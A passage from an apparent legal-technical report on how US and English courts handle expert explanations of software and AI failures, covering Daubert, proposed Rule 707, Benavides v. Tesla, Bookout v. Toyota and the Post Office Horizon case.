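In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed cancer. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. A judge does not have to accept an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's bare word,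 and may conclude that the gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

A saliency map leaves several gaps. Suppose the map of the crash frame shows high scores on the road markings, and the expert's opinion is that a defective design caused the death. To get from the map to the opinion, the expert has to show that:

1. the model relied on the road markings;
2. this reliance made it miss the Tahoe;
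3. a reasonable design would not have relied on them in that way;
4. the car would then have braked early enough to save the victim.

The map is weak evidence for the first step and irrelevant to the others. An expert who erased the markings and saw the car brake would have strong evidence for the first two steps. Patching could supply similar evidence about an internal component. The other two steps require comparing designs and calculating stopping distances, whatever kind of explanation the expert starts from.

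A judge who applied the factors strictly would probably admit experimental results of this kind, as long as the expert described them as experiments, but would probably exclude a heat map offered as proof of cause. The expert might still show the map while explaining how the investigation began. Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, lets a party use an illustrative aid to help jurors understand the evidence. The aid is not evidence and normally stays out of the jury room, but jurors who have seen a vivid heat map may still treat it as evidence.

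There may never be a single answer to whether SHAP satisfies *Daubert*. *Joiner* also established that an appeals court may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion, and *Kumho Tire* applied the same deference to the judge's choice of how to test reliability. One judge could therefore admit a SHAP analysis and another could exclude a very similar one, and both rulings could survive an appeal.

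### Explanations chosen by opponents

Each side in a lawsuit pays its own experts and wants a particular answer. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues studied explanations under such conditions in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). An engineer debugging a model wants the explanation to be right, but a lender explaining a refusal has different interests from the rejected applicant, and the lender chooses the method and its settings. Several choices are defensible and give different answers, so the applicant cannot show that the lender's choice is wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the transparency duties that lawmakers, especially in the European Union, were planning to impose on AI.

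Suppose the victim's family sues the two companies that supplied the car's radar and its camera. The radar supplier's expert uses Integrated Gradients with the clear day as the baseline and assigns −0.27 to the camera and −0.23 to the radar. The camera supplier's expert uses Shapley values with the ordinary night as the baseline and assigns the whole shortfall to the radar. Both experts have calculated correctly and can cite published work supporting their method.

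A court would be wrong to exclude one expert merely because the other disagrees. According to the official note to the 2000 amendment of Rule 702, a party need not prove that its expert's conclusion is correct, only that it is reliable. Both experts may therefore testify, but the jury has no good way to choose between them because they have answered different questions.

A trial has protections that the rejected applicant lacks. Federal civil procedure requires an expert's written report to include the facts or data the expert considered, and the other side can question the expert under oath before trial about how many maps there were and why the jury will see this one. Draft reports, however, are mostly protected from disclosure. The 2000 note also lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the expert developed the opinion for the lawsuit and whether the expert adequately addressed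 obvious alternative explanations. If the judge learned that an expert had tried twenty baselines and reported one, the expert would be vulnerable on both counts.

Experiments limit this freedom but don't remove it. The two suppliers' experts could each run a counterfactual and agree that raising either reading enough makes the car brake, but they would still argue about which reading should have been higher.

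### Must the jury be able to understand it?

Rule 702(a) requires that the expert's knowledge will help the factfinder. Judges mostly use this requirement to test fit, or to exclude testimony that tells jurors what they already know. They seldom use it to require that jurors be able to follow the testimony, though it could be read that way, since an explanation doesn't help jurors who can't follow it.

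In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court noted that astronomy can help jurors decide whether a certain night was dark, but without some proven link it cannot help them decide whether a full moon made somebody behave irrationally. Saliency maps are vulnerable to the same objection in a design claim, because they do not compare one design with another.

Rule 403 comes closer to addressing comprehension. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The Court noted in *Daubert* that expert evidence can be "both powerful and quite misleading" because it is hard to evaluate, and that judges therefore have more control over experts than over ordinary witnesses. The rule still favours admission, because the danger must "substantially" outweigh the evidence's value. Difficulty alone does not justify exclusion,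 and the evidence with the most value as proof in a software case may also be the most technical.

Rule 403 may matter more for explanations that seem easy to understand than for complicated ones. Jurors would probably realize that they did not understand an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes. But a heat map with a red patch over the road markings seems to need no explanation, so jurors may take it as a picture of what the car "saw". A judge who finds that the map has little value as proof could exclude it because it could mislead them, while admitting a much more complicated experiment.

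Otherwise the courts rely on the trial to test expert testimony. The manufacturer in *Daubert* warned that weaker rules would leave juries confused by pseudoscience, and the Court called this "overly pessimistic about the capabilities of the jury". The Florida court in the Tesla case relied on later decisions that similarly leave testimony that is complex or open to attack to cross-examination if it has a sound basis.

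In *Quiet Technology v. Hurel-Dubois* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Florida considered testimony from an expert who had used a computer simulation of airflow to defend a part for aircraft engines. The other side argued that he had entered the wrong data and left out an important calculation. The court held that exposing such flaws in a generally reliable method is "precisely the role of cross-examination".

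Judges should now be more careful with that reasoning. Since December 2023, the proponent has had to show that the expert applied the method reliably to the facts, and an expert who used a wrong input may not have done so. A judge could no longer admit an explanation with a badly chosen baseline just because SHAP is generally reliable. Once the proponent has met this burden, the jury still has to deal with whatever remains difficult about the subject.

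American courts have come closest to recognising a right to a factfinder who understands the case when deciding whether to have a jury at all. In 1980 the Third Circuit held, in an antitrust case about Japanese electronics, that due process could justify trial by a judge if a case was too complex for a jury to decide rationally. The Ninth Circuit had refused to recognise such an exception to the right to a jury a year earlier, and the Supreme Court has never adopted one. Trial by a judge would not help much in a software case anyway, because the judge would usually be a lay factfinder too.

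### Proposed Rule 707

These rules assume that an expert testifies, and proposed Rule 707 was meant to cover cases where none does. The federal committee on evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if they would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

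Furman reports that the committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics objected to the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers a computer printout. Others thought the exemption too vague, or worried that the rule would encourage parties not to use experts.

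Opponents also questioned whether there was a problem to solve. The US Department of Justice told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without an expert and that judges could already require one. At a January hearing, a witness named Allman called the rule premature, having found no case in which a party had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section objected to modelling the rule on expert testimony at all, arguing that AI output is neither testimony nor opinion.

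The American College of Trial Lawyers, by contrast, endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often does the job of an expert. Federal public defenders said they were already seeing such evidence. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, told the committee that software may need no expert if it merely copies the contents of a phone, but that an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships is doing an expert's analysis.

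In May 2026 the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred a compromise that would ordinarily require the party to provide an expert but let the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The new draft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", removed the exemption for simple instruments, required advance notice to the other side, and left out facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

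### When the rule would reach an explanation

The redraft would apply only to evidence that is a product of artificial intelligence, is offered without an expert, and would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Most explanations of a machine failure would not meet the second condition, because a party will nearly always need an expert to prove why a model erred. The table applies the redraft to some likely exhibits.

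| Evidence | Who presents it | Rule on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map of the crash frame | An expert who ran the method | Rule 702 |
| Saliency map that the carmaker's software made automatically | A technician who printed it | Rule 707, if the map is a product of AI |
| A chatbot's later answer about why it gave bad advice | The user who asked | Rule 707 |
| The bad advice itself, to show what the victim read | The victim's relative | Neither |
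| The recorded brake score of 0.4, to show what the car calculated | A technician who read the log | Probably neither |

The draft's new definition of artificial intelligence makes the technician's map a hard case. It covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. The car's vision model plainly qualifies. But a program that calculates gradients or Shapley values from that model does arithmetic and makes no predictions, so a lawyer could argue that its map is not a product of AI. The 2025 wording would clearly have covered the map. The committee changed that wording in response to the complaint that it was too broad, and may have left some explanation tools outside the rule.

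A party could sometimes satisfy Rule 707 with an expert the jury never sees. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, told the committee she assumed that "provide an expert" would not always mean live testimony, since parties already submit experts' written statements at *Daubert* hearings. The jury might then receive a printed explanation that nobody in the courtroom could defend or be cross-examined about. The committee's draft note therefore suggests instructing jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

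### Validation in place of explanation

The draft note also covers AI systems that nobody can explain. Under the note, if the proponent cannot explain the process, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. But the proponent may overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

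Judge Richard Sullivan, a member of the committee, had explained why an exception like this might be necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes him as saying that technology was reaching a point where no witness could explain how a machine learns. He said this did not make the technology unreliable, but it would not fit the traditional *Daubert* analysis.

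The exception makes sense for AI output offered as true. If a face-recognition system has matched thousands of known faces with very few mistakes, under conditions like those of the crime, a jury can learn a lot from its match without knowing how it works. Under the note, judges would consider how similar the conditions were, whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether independent evaluators and the other side had access to the system, and whether anyone could reproduce the output.

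Validating a model does not establish why it failed in a particular case. A carmaker could prove that its software detects 96 per cent of stopped vehicles, and the jury would still not know why it missed the Tahoe or whether a better design would have detected it. The low error rate may, however, be relevant to whether the design was reasonable.

A record of correct diagnoses could substitute for an explanation of how a diagnostic method works. Suppose an expert uses an AI system to diagnose software failures and cannot say how it reaches its diagnoses. By the draft note's reasoning, a judge could accept the system if it had correctly diagnosed many failures with known causes, similar to the one in dispute. An expert would have to collect those failures by planting faults or by confirming causes through experiments, and the base-rate problem in the radar example would remain. The committee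 has not adopted the draft note, so it does not bind judges. Proskauer nevertheless advises lawyers to prepare validation and explainability materials now, since the principles behind Rule 702 will probably shape any final rule.

### Roth, Bellin and the case for the present rules

*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) sets out the general argument for treating machines somewhat like witnesses. A witness may be insincere, mistaken or unclear, and a machine can mislead a jury in similar ways if its designers wrote bad assumptions into it or its operators gave it poor data. Oaths and physical presence don't expose these faults, so Roth proposed other safeguards, including access to the program before trial and the use of a machine's earlier inconsistent outputs to challenge it. The second of these would be a simple and rather effective way to test a language model's account of its own error, because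 the opposing lawyer could ask the model the same question 50 times and read out the different answers.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI statements. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and judges generally exclude it unless an exception applies. The federal rule covers only statements by a person, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's statements. Bellin sees a gap where lay witnesses repeat what a chatbot said, and extending the rule would close that gap without adding a separate reliability test.

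The proposal would be easy to apply when a lawyer asks a chatbot to explain its own failure, because the answer would be an out-of-court statement about a disputed fact. It is harder to apply to a saliency map, which contains no statement in words. It might also produce strange arguments over exceptions. For example, a company's own statements are usually admissible against it, so plaintiffs might argue that whatever its chatbot said about the failure counts as the company's statement. Furman's committee thought the present hearsay rule fit AI poorly, since the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

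Supporters of the present rules can point to Rule 701, which bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that depend on technical or specialised knowledge. A user who repeated a chatbot's diagnosis might violate it. Roth answered that under current law a judge could still admit a program's analytical conclusions through a lay witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702, and told the committee that this was untenable. The objection to relying on Rule 701 is that the witness can claim to be reporting what appeared on a screen rather than giving an opinion.

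### The October 2026 meeting and after

The committee put off the decision so that it could hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the members that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. The committee was considering a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that one side says generative AI has fabricated. The draft would let a party with real evidence of fabrication make the other side prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. It would not apply to an honest but mistaken explanation of a crash.

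Rule 707 remains a draft. Law360 reports that the wider AI project has raised concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. The U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists the evidence committee's next meeting as 14 April 2027. Furman had told members that a rule published for comment in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so one published in 2027 would probably have to wait until December 2029. According to Bloomberg Law, one advantage of the delay is that it may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

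## How have courts and juries handled machine failures so far?

Courts have had to decide some cases under the existing rules while the rulemakers wait for more. The fullest record comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case over the Key Largo crash. On 26 June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which expert opinions and claims would go to the jury.

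### What the car recorded

The plaintiffs' most useful exhibit was an "augmented video" from the car, which showed what its software had detected on the road. Their two main experts relied on it. Alan Moore is a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings specializes in the safety of autonomous systems. Cummings said the software had detected the stop sign from about 61 metres away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in a little over two seconds.

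For several years the plaintiffs did not have this evidence. The car had sent a snapshot of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then marked its own copy for deletion. The Florida Highway Patrol did not get the Autopilot data during its investigation, and the plaintiffs later accused Tesla of keeping the data from investigators. Tesla maintained it could not find the snapshot. In 2024 specialists working for the plaintiffs, including a hacker known as greentheonly, recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer, along with signs that Tesla had received a copy. Tesla then found its copy. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it.

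The snapshot let the plaintiffs show jurors that the car had detected the hazard and kept going, a point that needs little technical explanation. Without it, the two sides would probably have argued about whether the car had detected anything. The video did not show why the software failed to act.

### What the plaintiffs' experts could say

Tesla asked Bloom to exclude both experts. She ruled on each opinion separately.

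| Alleged fault | Moore | Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot did not check properly that the driver was paying attention | Admitted | Admitted |
| Drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for | Admitted | Admitted |
| The car detected obstacles but neither warned nor braked | Admitted | Admitted |
| Tesla did not train drivers properly | Excluded | Admitted |
| Tesla released unfinished "beta" software | Excluded | Not challenged |

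Moore used the car's logs to assess driver monitoring. Autopilot judged attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and after three warnings it locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. McGee had received about one such "strikeout" per commute and took 2.5 minutes on average to reset the system. Moore thought a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash, because McGee had already had a strikeout on that drive and would have been steering for himself. In Moore's view, even the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would probably have made McGee more careful.

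Tesla replied that a harsher penalty would have changed the history of strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that day. Bloom called the argument persuasive but held that it affected the opinion's weight rather than its admissibility, because an expert's opinion must be reliable but need not be certain. Moore had also cited an "empirical study" that consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that these were not a study but admitted the opinion because an engineer may rely on experience. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension itself.

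The opinion about unsuitable roads had firmer support. The car's navigation system could identify the type of road, and the software already had a setting that made Autosteer unavailable. Moore pointed to other manufacturers that restricted their systems to the roads they were designed for. Tesla objected that those systems needed stricter limits because they let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom again left the dispute to the jury.

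Bloom excluded Moore's other two opinions because only Moore's own word connected them to the evidence, the fault that the Supreme Court had identified in *Joiner*. Moore never said what training McGee had lacked or how it would have helped. When asked about the beta software, he said that the opinion "speaks for itself".

Cummings reached the same conclusion about training, and Bloom admitted her opinion. Cummings cited McGee's testimony that he received no training and statements by Tesla's witnesses that drivers learn mainly by trial and error. She also used a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. She had no scientific study showing that Autopilot's name or messages confused drivers, and Bloom did not require one.

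These rulings were fairly generous. Bloom required the plaintiffs to show admissibility by a preponderance of the evidence, but she mostly cited decisions older than the December 2023 amendment to Rule 702. She also left several weaknesses in Moore's reasoning to the jury, some of which a stricter judge might have resolved first. An expert with a SHAP analysis could not count on the same leniency, because experience is a poor substitute for testing when the opinion rests on a computational method.

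### Why the cause of the missed braking did not matter

Moore's report did contain a causal explanation. He thought the car had failed to warn or brake probably because of the angle of the parked Tahoe, visual noise, the lighting, the car's speed, and a lack of information about lanes and free space. He acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded the emergency brakes should have triggered.

In a footnote, Bloom called Moore's reasons "ultimately not material", although they might seem to support Tesla's argument that its systems were meant to avoid vehicles ahead in the same lane, not the side of a stationary one. The plaintiffs' complaint was that Tesla had designed a car that would not react in those conditions, so explaining its failure to react did not answer the complaint.

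Florida has let plaintiffs prove a design defect under either of two tests since a 2015 decision of its supreme court, as the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains from the defence side. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger.

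In the brake example, the choice of test affects what jurors must understand. Under the consumer expectations test, jurors decide whether a buyer would expect the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and they need not know which sensor gave the low reading. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff might propose lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. Jurors would then need to know whether the lower threshold would have triggered the brakes, and to weigh the 280 extra needless stops in the invented logs.

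The consumer-expectations test shifts the difficulty to judging what people believed. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that with Autopilot on, a car heading for a large, dense object would most likely brake to a complete stop, even if it could not identify the object. The owner's manual, which McGee had not read, told drivers never to depend on emergency braking and warned that above 50 miles per hour the cruise control might not brake for a vehicle only partly in the lane. Jurors can weigh these statements without understanding neural networks.

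Cummings benefited from the same rule. She could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or whether they had failed independently. The plaintiffs attributed this to the systems, which they called "opaque" because complex algorithms ran them. Tesla argued that she knew too little about how the systems interacted. Bloom held that she did not need to explain this, so the software's opacity did not help Tesla on this point.

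Cummings did offer one explanation that concerned the learned part of the system. She quoted the manual, which said that people would label barriers for the computer vision system only on or near freeways and highways. Tesla therefore let drivers use Autopilot where it knew the training data were sparse, which in Bloom's summary made the system effectively blind there. A shortage of labelled examples could explain why a car did not detect an obstacle, but in the video this car had detected the edge of the road and the Tahoe. Sparse data might still have made the detections too uncertain to act on, but Bloom's order does not indicate that anyone tested this.

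### Is a learned error a manufacturing defect?

The plaintiffs also claimed that the car was defectively manufactured. They had no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's intended design, but asked Bloom to let the claim proceed because experts had not yet settled how to classify mistakes in developing AI. She refused. A manufacturing defect arises when something goes wrong in making a particular item, whereas a fault throughout a product line is a design defect.

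Her reasoning suits software that a company copies identically into every car. If every copy misreads the same scene, a plaintiff in Florida will normally have to call the error a design defect or a failure to warn. A corrupted download in one car could be a manufacturing defect. The classification is less obvious when training produces behaviour that the engineers would have removed had they noticed it. One can argue that such a model departs from its intended design, but then almost any error would be a manufacturing defect.

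Bloom also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. The failure-to-warn claim went to trial alongside the design claim. The messages on the car's screen told drivers what to do without mentioning the danger of death or injury, and a jury could find that the electronic manual was too hard to reach.

### Tesla's crash tests

Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a 2019 Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to see how their collision warnings and automatic brakes responded to parts of the Key Largo scene. Tesla wanted to show that no car of that model year would have prevented the crash.

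Bloom asked whether each test was substantially similar to the accident, the usual requirement when a party re-creates an accident for a jury. Harrington had run the first set in daylight, at 25 miles per hour, towards the rear of a dummy vehicle in the same lane. Bloom excluded that set because the dispute was about a car approaching the side of a parked vehicle at night. She admitted the second set, in which drivers approached a target side-on at about 60 miles per hour in the dark and steered away at the last moment. She also admitted the third set, in which a robot drove at a black 2010 Tahoe parked behind copies of the road signs, with a traffic light flashing in time with the one in the car's video.

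None of the test cars was a Tesla, and Harrington had left their driver-assistance systems off. Tesla said leaving them off matched the crash because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. Since that was in dispute, Bloom said she would probably instruct jurors that the systems were off and leave them to decide how much of Autopilot was working in McGee's car.

These tests bear on whether better braking was feasible in 2019, but they could not show why McGee's car failed to brake. To investigate that, an expert could have edited the recorded frames to change the Tahoe's angle or improve the light, one change at a time, and run them through the car's own software. This would have tested each of Moore's reasons separately. Bloom's order mentions no such experiment by either side. Tesla was much better placed to run one, but the plaintiffs had little legal need for it.

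### The verdict and the appeal

In his closing argument at the trial in the summer of 2025, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that even the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. In August the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Total compensatory damages were about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier.

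The plaintiffs argued at trial that the car lacked three technologies: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The lack of any one could have supported a finding of defect, so the verdict does not establish why the car failed to brake, or even that jurors thought it should have braked.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the verdict lacked reliable expert evidence and that the design theories failed as a matter of law. She refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised nothing new. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement that it says limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory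 award. This limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by four business groups, argues that the three technologies were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary consumers would not have expected them. It adds that a car built to brake for hazards outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and that a reasonable trade-off should not be judged a defect in hindsight. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award. The case was still pending after the groups filed their brief in July, according to the U.S.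 Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The Chamber has a point about braking, because a company can reasonably choose to miss some hazards to avoid false alarms, and a test based on expectations may hide that choice from jurors. Its argument is weaker on restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, because federal crash investigators had urged carmakers to do this in 2017 and Tesla's own expert agreed that the company could have done it. If the appeals court decides that consumers have no settled expectations about such features, future plaintiffs in Florida will have to prove a reasonable alternative design. The reasons Bloom left in a footnote would then matter a great deal, because a lower threshold might have helped if poor lighting had weakened the detection, but perhaps not if the software ignored side-on vehicles altogether.

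### States and countries with other tests

California limits the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. In more technical cases, jurors weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify the design. A plaintiff with the Florida evidence could therefore face a very different task in California, or in the many states that expect plaintiffs to show an alternative design.

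Most states also let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and the evidence makes other causes unlikely. A plaintiff can win this way when a new television catches fire and destroys the evidence. The inference is harder to draw when a car using driver-assistance software hits a parked vehicle, because distracted drivers do the same in cars of every kind.

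The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce, or if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The rule gives the manufacturer a stronger reason than the claimant to explain the error.

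### Bookout v. Toyota

An Oklahoma jury heard a detailed account of how software could have caused a crash, although the software did not use machine learning. In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped off a highway and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout said the car had accelerated by itself and the brakes had not stopped it. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal.

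The Camry had an electronic throttle. A computer read the position of the accelerator pedal and set the throttle to match. Michael Barr, a software engineer, examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs under strict secrecy. He testified that the program divided its work among many small tasks, and that one of them, which the court called "Task X", calculated the throttle angle. The same task also ran several of the safety checks. Barr's account of the failure went like this:

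1. A fault in the computer's memory changes a single bit, a 0 or a 1, in the data that the operating system uses to schedule tasks.
2. Task X stops running, while the other tasks carry on.
3. The throttle stays open because nothing updates it.
4. The safety checks inside Task X have stopped too, so they cannot detect the problem.

Experts had checked this by deliberately stopping the task in a test car. The throttle stayed open, and if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, a remaining safeguard did not act until the driver released the brake. Researchers disable components of neural networks in much the same way to see what they do. But Barr did not have to infer the task's purpose from experiments, because a programmer had written it to do a defined job.

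Barr's evidence was strong on general causation and weaker on specific causation. A changed bit disappears when the computer restarts, so the car held no trace of one. Barr relied on circumstantial evidence, including a long skid mark that suggested Bookout had been braking, and testified that a software failure was more likely than not the cause. NASA engineers who studied Toyota's system for the US government reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause for dangerous acceleration, though they could not rule one out.

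In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before jurors could consider punitive damages. Jurors did not have to identify which bit had changed or whether Task X was the part that failed. In the same month a federal judge in California, applying Georgia law, let another acceleration case against Toyota go to trial even though the experts could not identify the precise software error. Toyota soon began negotiating to settle the remaining cases.

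### Trials that Tesla won

Two California juries had already decided Autopilot cases in Tesla's favour. Justine Hsu said that Autopilot was on when her Model S swerved into the centre divider of a city street, and that the airbag broke her jaw. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers clearly enough that Autopilot was not a self-driving system.

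The other case came closer to a dispute over what the software did. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway at about 65 miles per hour in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers were badly hurt. Their lawyer argued that Autopilot had turned the wheel, and showed jurors an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a possible fault. Tesla answered that engineers write such analyses to prevent problems, that Lee had drunk alcohol, and that nobody could establish that Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

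The internal analysis was evidence that the fault was conceivable, but it fell well short of showing that it happened. The plaintiffs in that case had no recording like the one from Key Largo. Another difference is that the injured people in the California cases had been in the Tesla, whereas Benavides was the first case of its kind with a third-party victim, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Jurors may have found it harder to hold a bystander to the warnings in an owner's manual. With so few verdicts, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

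### Explanations that no jury heard

The most complete public explanation of a crash involving a learned system came from accident investigators. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the car's logs with Uber's cooperation. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms.

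This account of the Uber crash involves both a learned classifier and hand-written rules for using its output, and much of the fault lies in the rules. The investigators could see that discarding Herzberg's earlier positions was dangerous without knowing why the network changed its labels. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, so no jury had to assess the explanation.

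Settlements have also ended the cases most likely to test a causal explanation of a machine failure in 2026. Electrek reported that by February Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot suits since the Florida verdict. In September Tesla settled a case about a Model S that drove into a fire engine on a Californian highway in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The fire engine was standing across the lanes at about four in the morning, so the parties might well have had to argue about why the system did not respond to a large stationary vehicle. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla also settled a case in June over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system.

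The court did reach a decision in the January 2026 ruling on the frozen touchscreen, but only because the driver had no expert. It therefore did not weigh competing explanations.

### A judge without a jury

The most thorough trial of whether software was at fault took place in England. The Post Office had demanded money from people who ran its branches over shortfalls reported by its accounting system, Horizon, and had prosecuted hundreds of them. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), more than 500 people sued, most of whom had no conviction. Mr Justice Fraser heard the case without a jury, as is normal in English civil trials. He had long experience of technical disputes, so he was better prepared than most lay factfinders.

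The trial on Horizon concerned general causation, meaning whether bugs could have created shortfalls like those the branches reported. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, worked largely from the supplier's records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued statistically that bugs could account for only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected this argument because its assumptions were unsound. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat" and found that the early versions of Horizon were not robust.

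The parties settled days before the trial judge gave judgment, so he never had to decide what had caused each claimant's shortfall. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The trial judge had found internal records of earlier failures more useful than a calculation of how rarely the system went wrong. If the developer of a learned system kept a log of known errors, that log would probably also be more useful than such a calculation.

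### The causal questions juries have answered

In *Bookout* and the Californian Autopilot trials, the main question was whether the driver or the machine had caused the crash. The Florida jury could blame both. Its hardest causal question was whether McGee would have been watching the road if Autopilot had been unavailable where he crashed, or if he had risked losing access to it for a week. Psychology and common sense help answer that more than computer science does.

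None of these juries had to decide why a trained model had turned a particular input into a particular output. None considered a SHAP analysis, a saliency map or an experiment on a network's internal activations, and no reported verdict elsewhere is known to have depended on one. The Florida jurors came closest. They saw a video of what the software had detected and heard experts disagree about what it should have done next.

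The lack of such evidence does little to show whether jurors could use it, because plaintiffs in Florida did not need it, Tesla had little reason to volunteer it, and many of the other cases settled. A plaintiff who has to prove an alternative design has more reason to commission it, because the carmaker will probably reply that that design would have missed the obstacle too.

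## How well do jurors understand technical and statistical evidence?

No known verdict has depended on a SHAP analysis or a saliency map, so the best evidence of how jurors would handle one comes from other technical subjects. For about forty years, psychologists have studied how jurors handle such subjects, mostly through mock-juror studies, in which volunteers read or watch trial evidence and then give a verdict or answer questions. The evidence has included DNA matches, fingerprints and research on toxic chemicals, which raise many of the same difficulties as an expert's account of why a model erred.

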